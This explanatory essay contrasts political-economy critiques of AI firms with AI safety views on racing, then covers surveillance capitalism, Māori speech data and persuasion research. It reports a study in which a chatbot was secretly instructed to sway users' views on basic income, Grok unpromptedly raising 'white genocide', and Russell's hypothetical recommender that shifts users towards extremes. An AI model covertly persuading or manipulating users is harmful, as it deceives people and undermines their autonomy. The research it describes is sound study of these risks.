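# Political-economy critiques of AI companies and the AI safety field's view of the same firms

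## Two ways of studying an AI company

Two groups of researchers explain the behaviour of companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic in different ways. Political-economy critics are scholars, mostly in or near AI ethics, who trace the harms of AI to the business models and power of the companies that build it. Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets, labour and state power shape one another. AI safety researchers study how to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from advanced AI. When they write about the companies, they mostly argue that competition gives them too little reason to be careful.

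Both groups accept that AI companies rush products out, and ChatGPT is the best-known case. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, alongside its GPT-4 model. In mid-November 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI researchers, was working on a chatbot, and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Reuters reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in a story that Inside Retail carried in June 2026. The Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times report, describes the same worry about rivals and adds that executives thought an early release would bring in feedback for the next model.

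Safety researchers had described the mechanism three years earlier. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the point that testing a system takes time, which matters more in a race. A company that cuts its testing gets ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. All of them may then finish in the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products.

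Critics emphasise the investor's role. According to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, ChatGPT came after Microsoft invested a further $2 billion and pushed OpenAI to halt work on more advanced models and build an application on an existing one. Microsoft had the technology months before the public did and put it into its own software ahead of competitors. The alleged halt is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report that GPT-4 was nearly ready by then. Otherwise the two explanations are compatible, since a rival can give a company a reason to hurry while an investor provides the means. But they suggest different remedies. If the problem is the race, the companies need some way of slowing down together, but this would not solve a problem with who controls them.

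### The critics' terms

In *The Political Economy of African AI* (2024), a primer from the policy centre Research ICT Africa, Timcke, Makumbirofa and colleagues recommend that researchers begin with four questions from Henry Bernstein, a scholar of agrarian change: who owns what, who does which work, who gets what, and how they use it. For ChatGPT, the answers include the Microsoft data centres that trained and ran OpenAI's models, the researchers and poorly paid raters whose judgements shape such systems, Microsoft's early access, and the further $10 billion that Microsoft committed after the product's success. The primer presents political economy as a framework, not a set of testable propositions, so no single fact could refute it, though facts can refute particular claims made with it.

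*Accumulation* means reinvesting profit in assets that bring in more profit. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's demand for computing to improve its cloud service for training models, then sold the improved service to other customers. Common Wealth also applies the term to knowledge. Universities, start-ups and users contribute data and ideas, which a few companies turn into their own assets.

*Rent* is income that an owner draws from controlling access to something others need, as a landlord does, beyond any return for producing it. Common Wealth finds two kinds in the AI industry. Cloud companies collect an infrastructure rent when they lease out computing. They collect an intellectual rent when they sell software that costs almost nothing to copy, at a price kept high by secrecy. In textbook economics, an innovator's extra profit lasts until competitors adopt the innovation; secret code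 and intellectual property rights delay that adoption. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* (2023) likewise calls Amazon, Microsoft and Google "digital landlords". The comparison fits software better than data centres, which companies have to build and replace, so part of any cloud bill is an ordinary return on investment. Common Wealth puts the three companies' capital spending on cloud computing at only 9 to 12 per cent of their cloud revenue, but that figure is for 2021, before the present construction boom.

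*Market power* is a seller's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. A start-up that cannot afford a data centre must accept a cloud company's terms, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65 per cent of the world cloud market when Common Wealth wrote. A large share alone does not prove market power, because the three companies can still undercut one another. Google, for example, long kept its cloud prices low, at a loss, to win customers. Critics see such losses as a sign of strength. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes companies rich enough to lose money on one AI product after another and still end up better off in the long run.

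The critics' most important distinction is between blaming a decision and blaming a structure. Blaming a decision means holding that Altman should have waited until March, whereas blaming a structure means holding that almost anyone in Altman's position, with the same investor and the same market, would have done much the same, and that a new chief executive would change little. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), describes structures as lasting patterns of power that emerge when many separate choices line up. Mühlhoff gives the example of someone who cannot see these patterns and so denies that there is a gender pay gap because each woman, considered individually, earns a competitive wage. Structural blame does not acquit anyone, and Mühlhoff objects just as much to excusing those who profit from a pattern on the grounds that each contributed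 only a little.

This is why critics often decline to discuss whether a given product is good. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute asks whether society gains from OpenAI's unaccountable power, Microsoft's monopoly and the business model behind both, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The report also plays down ChatGPT's novelty, treating it as one more step in a "bigger-is-better" approach to AI that benefits companies already holding large amounts of data and computing power.

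### The safety field's terms

A *rational actor* is a decision-maker who picks whichever option best serves its goals, given what it expects others to do. A company that ships in November because it expects a rival to ship in December is acting rationally in this sense, whatever one thinks of the goal. Askell and colleagues also treat companies, for much of their argument, as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but call it an abstraction and use it as a worst case because they expect a company's other motives to mostly favour caution. They also warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

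Real releases are harder to interpret than the model implies, because a single release or delay rarely shows which motive was at work. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, soon after Altman had declared a "code red" over a new Google model. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of applications, said the launch was not a direct result of the code red, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so. In September 2026, the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI may have put conscience ahead of competition, or it may have expected a scandal to cost more than a delay. The announcement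 came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under new pressure over the abuse of its models.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, faulty brakes endanger pedestrians who never bought the car. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms defendants rather than its buyers. Companies spend too little on preventing such harms because the people harmed are not customers who can take their money elsewhere. Liability law and regulation can make companies bear these costs. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that drug makers, who also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety.

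A *collective action problem* is a situation in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two companies each skip a month of testing for fear of coming second, and neither gains a lead, but both products are less reliable. This is a collective action problem only if the companies themselves would prefer that everyone tests. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies do. If they did not, the harm to the public would be a plain externality, and helping the companies to cooperate would not reduce it. Cooperation between companies can also harm the public. A price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it, but their customers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from solving it. Safety researchers who want rivals to agree on testing therefore have to explain how such an agreement differs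 from a cartel. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can hold to a common level of safety and still compete in research.

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different interests and knows more. For example, a board that wants a cautious launch gets its test results from executives who want a quick one. In the standard case, the principals are shareholders and the agents are managers, and shareholders can vote the managers out as a last resort. Shareholders at many technology companies cannot do this. According to Common Wealth, Google's founders held 51.5 per cent of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, at the end of 2023, through a class of shares that made up about 7 per cent of all shares.

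A collective action problem is itself a structural explanation, since things can go wrong without anyone being greedy or careless. Askell and colleagues take the companies and their owners as given and examine how competition affects them. Political economists also ask how those owners came to control the field, and who works for them and on what terms.

### Who the two groups are

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017; it is now an independent think tank concerned with the power of technology companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru set up the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, a year after her disputed exit from Google. The critics' main academic conference is FAccT, short for fairness, accountability and transparency. It grew out of a small technical workshop held in 2014, became a conference in 2018 and took its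 present name in 2020. Critics publish there, in journals of media studies, sociology and law, and in books and policy reports.

On the safety side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside that institute and became an independent non-profit organisation in 2021. Many other safety researchers work for the companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and Jain's team is also at OpenAI. Safety research appears at machine learning conferences, as preprints, in company reports and on specialist web forums, so the two groups mostly publish in different places. Some critics have also worked inside the industry, as Crawford did at Microsoft Research when drawing attention to bias in big data in 2013.

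AI ethics is a wider field than political-economy critique, and much of it barely addresses ownership. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) traces the field's rise to around 2013, when researchers showed that systems trained on past data repeated past discrimination, for instance in online advertising. Computer scientists responded with fairness metrics, numerical tests of, for example, whether a lending model wrongly rejects one group more often than another. Companies and institutes wrote statements of principle. Political-economy critics attack both responses. Mühlhoff argues that work on fairness metrics amounts to free bug-fixing for the industry unless it also confronts the profit that companies draw from unfair systems, and that ethics guidelines distract from whether the public wants the technology at all. Phan and colleagues add that companies fund much of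 this research and gain a better reputation in return.

Safety researchers who speak of "AI ethics" often mean only the fairness tradition. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) is a sympathetic survey by a mathematician who leans to the safety side. Its examples of AI ethics concerns are bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use, but not market power or ownership. Häggström also describes AI safety narrowly, with the risk of human extinction at its centre, whereas Askell and colleagues include biased credit decisions and lost jobs among the harms that responsible developers should prevent.

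The critics also disagree about capitalism. The economist Daron Acemoglu would repair the market economy with strong antitrust law and protection for workers and consumers, and thinks that AI could then complement workers instead of replacing them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) summarises his position with approval. Yanis Varoufakis, also an economist, holds that the large technology companies have left capitalism behind and live like feudal lords by renting out digital space, a view that *Latent-surrealism* (2026) applies to paid image generators. Timcke and colleagues accept that these companies may represent a new mode of production, but stress how much carries over from earlier capitalism. A critic who blames monopoly can hope that breaking up the largest companies will help, while one who blames the pursuit of profit itself will expect several smaller companies to behave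 much like the big one.

Safety researchers disagree over whether to work with the companies or stop them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another AI company, promising to put safety first. In 2024, Häggström reported that large parts of the field increasingly felt such work would no longer be enough. Researchers had no convincing plan for giving very capable systems goals that match human values, many now expected such systems within years instead of decades, and some had concluded that somebody would have to slow AI development itself.

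## Google's advertising business and the theory of surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff's account of Google is the best-known attempt to explain a technology company's conduct by how it earns money. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses *surveillance capitalism* to mean an economy that turns records of human behaviour into predictions for sale. She developed the theory in *Big other* (2015) from two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, and added a history of the company in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019).

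### From search logs to advertisements

*How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* (Zuboff, 2019), an extract from the book, describes the data that a search produces beyond the words typed, including the spelling and phrasing of the query, the time spent on a page, the pattern of clicks and the user's location. At first Google stored these logs haphazardly and ignored them. Then its engineers realised that the logs could improve the search engine and help to build a spell checker, a translator and voice recognition. Better results attracted more users, who produced more data. Zuboff calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle" and does not object to it, because Google used everything it took from users to improve the service for them.

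The cycle brought in little money, however. By 1999 Google was receiving seven million searches a day and had raised $25 million from two venture capital firms, but it had no dependable source of revenue. It earned most of its revenue by licensing its search engine to portals such as Yahoo!. Its advertising team had seven members, most of whom shared the founders' dislike of advertising. Sergey Brin and Larry Page had written in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

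This changed after the dot-com crash, when investors pressed Google for revenue. According to Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, advertisers had until 2001 picked the search terms beside which their advertisements would appear. Google now used its logs to match advertisements to searches itself. The matching relied on what Zuboff calls *behavioural surplus*, meaning behavioural data beyond what a company needs to run or improve its service. She calls the results *prediction products*, which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later. Advertisers buy these products, so they are Google's customers. Zuboff regards users as the source of the raw material, rather than as customers, workers or, as the popular saying has it, the product.

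Predicting clicks was very valuable to Google because advertisers bid for places on the results page but pay only when somebody clicks. Suppose that a florist bids $2 a click and a bookshop bids $1. If Google knew nothing about its users, it would do best to show the florist's advertisement. But if it estimates from its logs that 1 user in 100 will click on the florist's advertisement and 3 in 100 on the bookshop's, it can expect an average of 2 cents each time it shows the florist's and 3 cents each time it shows the bookshop's. By showing the bookshop's, Google earns 50% more from the same bids and the same users. The company's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff attributes this growth to the behavioural surplus, though Google also gained many users and advertisers in those years.

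### From prediction to control

In Zuboff's account, competition then pushed the companies to collect more data, because more data made for better predictions. Varied data helped more than additional data of the same kind, so they began collecting it from homes, cars and bodies as well as the web. The Nest thermostat, for example, which Google's parent company owned, tracks movement in the house, can take in data from ovens, beds and fitness trackers, and uploads what it records to Google's servers.

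In the last step, the company makes its predictions come true by prompting people to do what it predicted. Zuboff calls the gains from this "economies of action". The augmented reality game Pokémon Go sent players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. Facebook altered what users saw to test whether it could change their moods. Varian suggested that a lender could stop a car from starting once the borrower fell behind on payments.

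Zuboff calls the power that these methods create *instrumentarian power*, the power to shape behaviour through networked devices for other people's profit. She contrasts it with totalitarian power, in which a state uses violence to make its subjects believe in something. A company with instrumentarian power does not care what people believe, provided that it can record their behaviour and direct it towards a sale. Zuboff writes that power used to come from owning the means of production and now comes from "ownership of the means of behavioral modification".

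Zuboff's evidence is much better for the early steps of her argument than for the last, the claim about steering people's behaviour. Revenue figures and the recollections of Google's own executives support her account of how Google came to use search logs to sell advertisements. For the claim about steering, she relies largely on people in the business describing what their technology can do, such as a data scientist at a drugstore chain who spoke of making five per cent of people do something they otherwise would not have done. Her examples also mix several kinds of influence. A lender who disables a car is coercing the driver and needs no insight into the driver's mind. A restaurant that pays to appear in a game gets more passers-by, much as it would from a better location. Facebook did try to influence users' emotions without their knowledge, but its experiment on some 689,000 users produced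 only very small changes in the wording of their posts.

Varian defends the business by arguing that people agree to it because they get something in return. Zuboff answers that users cannot make a fair bargain when they do not know what data Google collects or how it uses them. She cites a survey in which 91 per cent of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal data and "only 55%" were willing to share some information in exchange for free services. The 55 per cent is still a majority, which supports Varian a little, although being willing to share some information does not mean consenting to share everything.

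### An earlier theory with the same name

The sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the media scholar Robert McChesney had already used the phrase "surveillance capitalism" in 2014, in an article of that name in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. They applied it to practices that began half a century before Google. They follow an older Marxist argument that the American economy can produce more than it can profitably sell. They call the excess the economic surplus, which is unrelated to Zuboff's behavioural surplus. Military spending and marketing absorbed much of it after the Second World War, as did finance after the crisis of the 1970s. All three required information about people. Armies and intelligence agencies watched for enemies, advertisers studied customers and lenders assessed borrowers.

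Foster and McChesney treat Google as a latecomer to surveillance, one of several internet monopolies that took it over from older institutions. They give more space to Acxiom, a data broker that held around 1,500 pieces of information on each of more than 200 million Americans and sorted them into seventy lifestyle groups. Its customers included banks, insurers and carmakers, and it worked with the FBI and the Pentagon.

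Foster and McChesney's theory better explains a company like Acxiom, which had no popular free service to improve and so had no innocent early phase like Google's. It also gives the state a larger role than Zuboff's does. It is less useful for explaining why Google became so much more profitable than other search engines, which is the strongest part of Zuboff's account. Zuboff also disagrees with them about remedies. She thinks a democracy could outlaw surveillance capitalism and keep a market economy, whereas they trace surveillance to the way the market economy normally works.

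### Is it a new kind of capitalism?

Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation of capitalism". The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks she has mistaken ordinary capitalist competition for a new kind of capitalism. He argues that Google collects data because investors and rivals force it to seek profit, and that it would switch to any more profitable practice. Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, traces the mistake to Zuboff's earlier work. Her 1988 book on computers in the workplace used the word "capitalism" only once in nearly 500 pages, in a quotation. As late as 2009, she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted. Morozov thinks her later theory reflects her disappointment after expecting better from business.

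Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism is new because its companies depend less on the public. Industrial companies needed ordinary people as workers and customers, which gave those people some power over them. Henry Ford paid five dollars a day partly because his business depended on people who could afford cars. Google needs few employees and does not charge its users. In 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and employed 1.2 million people, while the three largest Silicon Valley companies had almost the same revenue in 2014 with 137,000 employees.

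The comparison shows a change but does not show that surveillance caused it. A company that sells software to paying customers also needs few workers, and commercial television had sold its viewers' attention to advertisers for decades before Google existed. One way to decide between Zuboff and Morozov is to look at what these companies do when another business becomes attractive. Google has since built up its cloud business, which involves no predictions about consumers, and this fits Morozov's picture of a company that seeks profit wherever it can find it. Zuboff may still be right that advertising revenue explains how Google treats its search users.

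### Is the power in the persuasion or the monopoly?

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow accepts that Google and Facebook are dangerous but denies that they can control people's minds. He told the podcast Machines Like Us that he thinks their weapon is a monopoly, and that it "is not an influence machine". In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, Doctorow (2020) objects that Zuboff believes the companies' sales pitches while distrusting everything else they say about themselves. Advertisers may be buying something that does not work very well, or they may have no alternative.

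Doctorow argues that most of what looks like mind control is finding the right people. A nappy company does well to advertise near maternity wards, and online data let it find new parents anywhere. The same methods help fraudulent lenders find people who are already desperate for money, which can do great harm but doesn't create the desperation. Some tricks, such as countdown timers on checkout pages, do get round people's judgement, but people grow used to them. The games company Zynga had an enormous hit with *FarmVille*, but had lost half its users two years after its peak. Zuboff takes the companies' constant demand for data as a sign that the data are very powerful. Doctorow suggests instead that data may lose their value quickly, so companies have to keep collecting more just to maintain their position.

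Monopoly gives these companies a more lasting influence. Doctorow reports that Google handled more than 86 per cent of web searches, and most people look only at the first few results. If Google ranks a false answer at the top, many people will believe it without anyone having to profile or manipulate them. He proposes breaking the company up.

Zuboff would expect a break-up of Google to disappoint, because in her theory competition drives companies to collect ever more data. Five smaller Googles might spy on people as much as the large one did. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) blames the rise of surveillance capitalism on an American democracy that "stood down", and she wants the law to forbid the practice whatever the size of the company. A break-up would help most where people object to being watched but have no good alternative, and least where they cannot tell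 which company is watching them, because then no company gains customers by stopping. A country could adopt both remedies.

### What data can buy

If Zuboff is right about economies of action, companies should be able to use behavioural data to change what people do as well as predict it. Advertising figures tend not to separate the two. When someone searches for "eBay" and clicks on an eBay advertisement, the click looks like a success for the advertiser, but that person was already going to eBay.

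The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis worked with eBay to test whether search advertising changes what people buy, in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). The company stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name on two search engines, and almost all the lost visitors arrived through the free links instead. It then stopped its other search advertising on Google in a random selection of American regions, where sales barely fell. New and infrequent customers did respond to the advertisements, but regular customers, who accounted for most of the spending, bought without them. The result comes from one very famous company, and a little-known shop might gain far more from advertising. Still, it shows that an accurate prediction of clicks can sell for a high price even when the advertising does little to change behaviour.

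*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues, offers evidence that personal data make advertising more persuasive. They used Facebook "likes" to guess whether people were extraverted or introverted, then showed them advertisements for a beauty retailer that either matched or clashed with that personality. Matching raised purchases by about half. But of the some 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements, 390 bought anything, or roughly one in 8,000. Doctorow argues that, in advertising generally, a tiny success rate remains tiny even after a large improvement. Critics of the study also objected that Facebook's own software chooses which members of an audience see an advertisement, so the matched and mismatched groups may have differed from the start.

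Research on political messages gives mixed support for targeting. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all changed attitudes, but did not find that tailoring the message to the person worked much better than one generic message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Tappin and others, in which tailoring made little difference to opinions about a basic income but did matter for an immigration policy.

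Chatbots are a harder test for sceptics because, unlike advertisements, they can answer a person's objections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. However, an earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), points out that persuasion has two stages, because people must receive a message before they can accept it. In such experiments, the researchers make sure that the first stage happens.

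Velez and colleagues examined both stages in a field experiment. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks to build their trust. They then divided 3,160 of these voters into groups at random. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

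The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects are 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first cannot be distinguished from zero. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate.

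The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the site, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. If the secret instructions had no effect on people who never saw a mention, the effect on those who did was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Part of the gap may be due to lower exposure, since the covert chatbot made its case in passing and at most once per conversation.

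A smaller test within the same study is more relevant to advertising. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The chatbot did not have to steer the conversation towards social media because the user had already raised it, just as a shopper might ask a chatbot which washing machine to buy. The low figure for covert persuasion about basic income is therefore less reassuring for shoppers than for voters.

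The experiment does not establish how far a chatbot could change what people buy, because it measured opinions about policies and social media. The researchers also paid people to use the chatbot and had it argue with every member of the covert group, whereas an advertiser would pick out the people most likely to respond. Together, the studies support a modest version of Zuboff's claim, which is that data help companies find receptive people and sometimes choose a more effective message. Because billions of people see advertisements every day, influencing one customer in several thousand can support a very profitable business, but an effect that small falls far short of control over any individual.

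### Russell's recommender

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, describes a different way the same business could end up steering people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers the software that chooses what social media users see next, and supposes that its designers have given it the goal of getting as many clicks as possible. The software can do this by learning what each person likes, as the designers expect, but also by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software may learn to push users towards extremes. The software has no political opinions or concept of a person, and this result doesn't require anyone at the company to have wanted it.

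The argument depends on software that plans beyond the next click. Suppose that a varied selection of articles gets clicks on a steady 10 per cent of visits, or 10 clicks over 100 visits. A narrower selection gets clicks on only 5 per cent of the first 20 visits, but by then the user has acquired a taste for it and clicks on 20 per cent of the remaining 80, for a total of 17 clicks. Although software that maximises the next click will keep to the varied selection, software that learns to maximise the total will choose the narrower one, and its designers will see only that clicks have increased.

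Russell and Zuboff reach very similar conclusions, each describing a system that starts by predicting people and ends by making them more predictable. But Russell describes a possible mechanism without measuring how often it operates, and he does not require anyone to have intended it. Zuboff writes that surveillance capitalists "gradually came to understand" the advantages of intervening. This difference affects blame, because in Russell's account an honest engineer who wanted to give people interesting articles could do the damage by accident.

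Russell's explanation begins when someone has written the wrong goal into the software, while a political-economy critic would also ask why the company chose clicks. The obvious answer is that advertisers pay for them. Varian's recommendation of "continuous experiments" suggests how the business model leads to that choice. A company can try one version of its software on some users and another on the rest, then keep whichever earns more. If an engineer replaced the click target with a good measure of what users value, and revenue fell, the company would probably restore the old target after the next experiment.

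Russell's remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it, instead of pursuing a fixed target. A technical difficulty, which Russell acknowledges, is that a recommender changes the preferences it is supposed to learn, so somebody must decide whether the user's earlier or later wishes count. The remedy would help a company that is harming its users by mistake, but it does nothing about a company that knows what it is doing. When a dishonest lender pays to reach people in financial trouble and the software finds them, the software has worked as both companies intended.

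Zuboff would remove the reason for choosing the harmful target by outlawing the trade in predictions about people. This would help in the lender's case. It would not protect the audience of a public broadcaster that sells no advertising but tells its recommender to maximise viewing time in order to prove its popularity. Russell's problem could arise there without surveillance capitalism. A company that depends on advertising probably needs both better software and a different source of revenue, and the revenue has to change first because the company would otherwise have no reason to keep the better software.

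### Companies that sell subscriptions

OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses mainly on selling subscriptions and access to their models. Subscribers are customers who can cancel if the service gets worse, which restores some of the mutual dependence that Zuboff finds missing at Google. But companies can also collect data from paying customers, as Nest did from buyers of its thermostat.

Both companies have also used some conversations to train their models. OpenAI has trained on ordinary users' chats unless they opt out, but excludes business customers by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking its individual users whether it could train on their chats. Under Zuboff's definition, data used to improve the service are not behavioural surplus, and training on conversations resembles Google's practice before 2001, when it used search logs to improve search. But an improved model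 also goes to businesses that had no part in those conversations, and the person who supplied the data gets only a small share of the benefit. Objections to such training therefore tend to rest on consent and on who gains, which are closer to the concerns of the theory of data colonialism.

Zuboff's theory becomes relevant again when AI companies sell advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see. Conversations used this way fit Zuboff's definition of behavioural surplus. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to keep the advertisements separate from the answers and to hide conversations from advertisers. Anthropic said the following month that its chatbot, Claude,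 would stay free of advertising. Google's history is a reason to be cautious about such promises, because its founders also opposed advertising until investors wanted revenue. But Google is only one case, and a company with millions of paying subscribers is under less pressure than Google was in 2001.

The theory explains very little about the sale of model access to other businesses. A bank that pays to run its documents through a model is buying computing and software, and the critics' arguments about control of cloud services and chips apply more directly. The theory also does not cover chatbot owners who want to change people's opinions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income for their experiment partly because AI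 developers have an interest in it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, chairs a non-profit organisation that studies the policy. Zuboff's instrumentarian power does not depend on what people believe, so the concept does not include attempts to change opinions, and a ban on selling predictions to advertisers would not prevent them.

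## Māori speech recordings and the theory of data colonialism

The managers of Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, hold that a company that builds products from recordings of the Māori language is taking something that belongs to the Māori people, even if it pays the individual speakers. They built speech recognition themselves from their own recordings, which they kept away from such companies. Zuboff's theory concerns a different practice, in which companies collect data to predict what their users will do. The Te Hiku case is a good test of the theory of data colonialism, which holds that taking data from human life continues the colonial appropriation of resources.

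### The recordings and the licence

Te Hiku had broadcast in Māori since the early 1990s and had a large archive of interviews with elders. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and its chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, wanted software to transcribe such interviews, because few people knew the language well enough to do it by hand. Training the software required recordings matched with text, which they did not have. They asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which even a beginner could do, and offered $5,000 to the community group that recorded the most. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt a free model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the first version was 86 per cent accurate.

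Foreign companies wanted similar recordings. 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018) describes how Lionbridge, a translation company, offered to pay Māori speakers to help it develop speech recognition. Jones feared that such companies would sell the language back to the people it came from. When the language-learning company Duolingo sought Māori data, Mahelona said, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

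Under colonial rule, the British confiscated Māori land after a series of wars, and from 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Some teachers beat pupils for speaking Māori. Fluent speakers became scarce, which is one reason recordings of them are now so valuable.

Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants the data must respect Māori values, use it only in ways the contributors agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that a version for Te Hiku's online language tools forbids using them for surveillance, for tracking or to build collections of Māori text or speech. Users must sign a binding agreement before they get access.

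In its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media rejects the argument, common among programmers, that everybody can benefit from open access. Its reason is that most indigenous people lack the resources to use public goods. If Te Hiku put its recordings online for anyone to use, a company with a data centre would gain much more from them than a Māori school would.

The licence offers limited protection. No other organisation had used it by 2022, and nobody could be sure a court would enforce it. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so it cannot stop a company from finding Māori speech elsewhere. Kukutai adds that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights.

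The licence's limits became clear in September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that 1,381 of those hours were in Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its competition. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked who had given OpenAI access to indigenous data and the right to build on them. OpenAI did not publish a list of the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of Te Hiku's were among them.

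### How well the system worked

Te Hiku later trained a new model on about 5,000 hours of speech. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The new model is less than a tenth of the size of Whisper. Time magazine, in a passage quoted by the Northern Advocate, put the model's accuracy at 92 per cent and rated it above large technology companies' efforts.

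But Te Hiku designed the test that produced its error rates. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) explains why they did not rely on FLEURS, a public test covering about a hundred languages. Its Māori section consists of translated Wikipedia sentences, some of them ungrammatical, and it appears to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers and gives priority to four who were born before 1930 and grew up with little English at home. As the model got better at transcribing those four, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence against FLEURS, but acknowledge that their own test favours the dialect of the far north.

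Whisper also improved. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, found that a later version gave "very good results" on Māori without any further training. The report's summary gives Whisper's accuracy as 96 per cent, but the section on transcription contains no accuracy test. The nearest figure in that section is a probability of 0.96 that one clip was in Māori, which measures how confidently Whisper identified the language. ElevenLabs, which sells a competing product, lists the same version of Whisper as getting 36.5 per cent of words wrong on FLEURS. Te Hiku's model was probably better at transcribing northern elders, the task its makers built it for, but these figures don't show how large its advantage was or whether it extended to other speakers.

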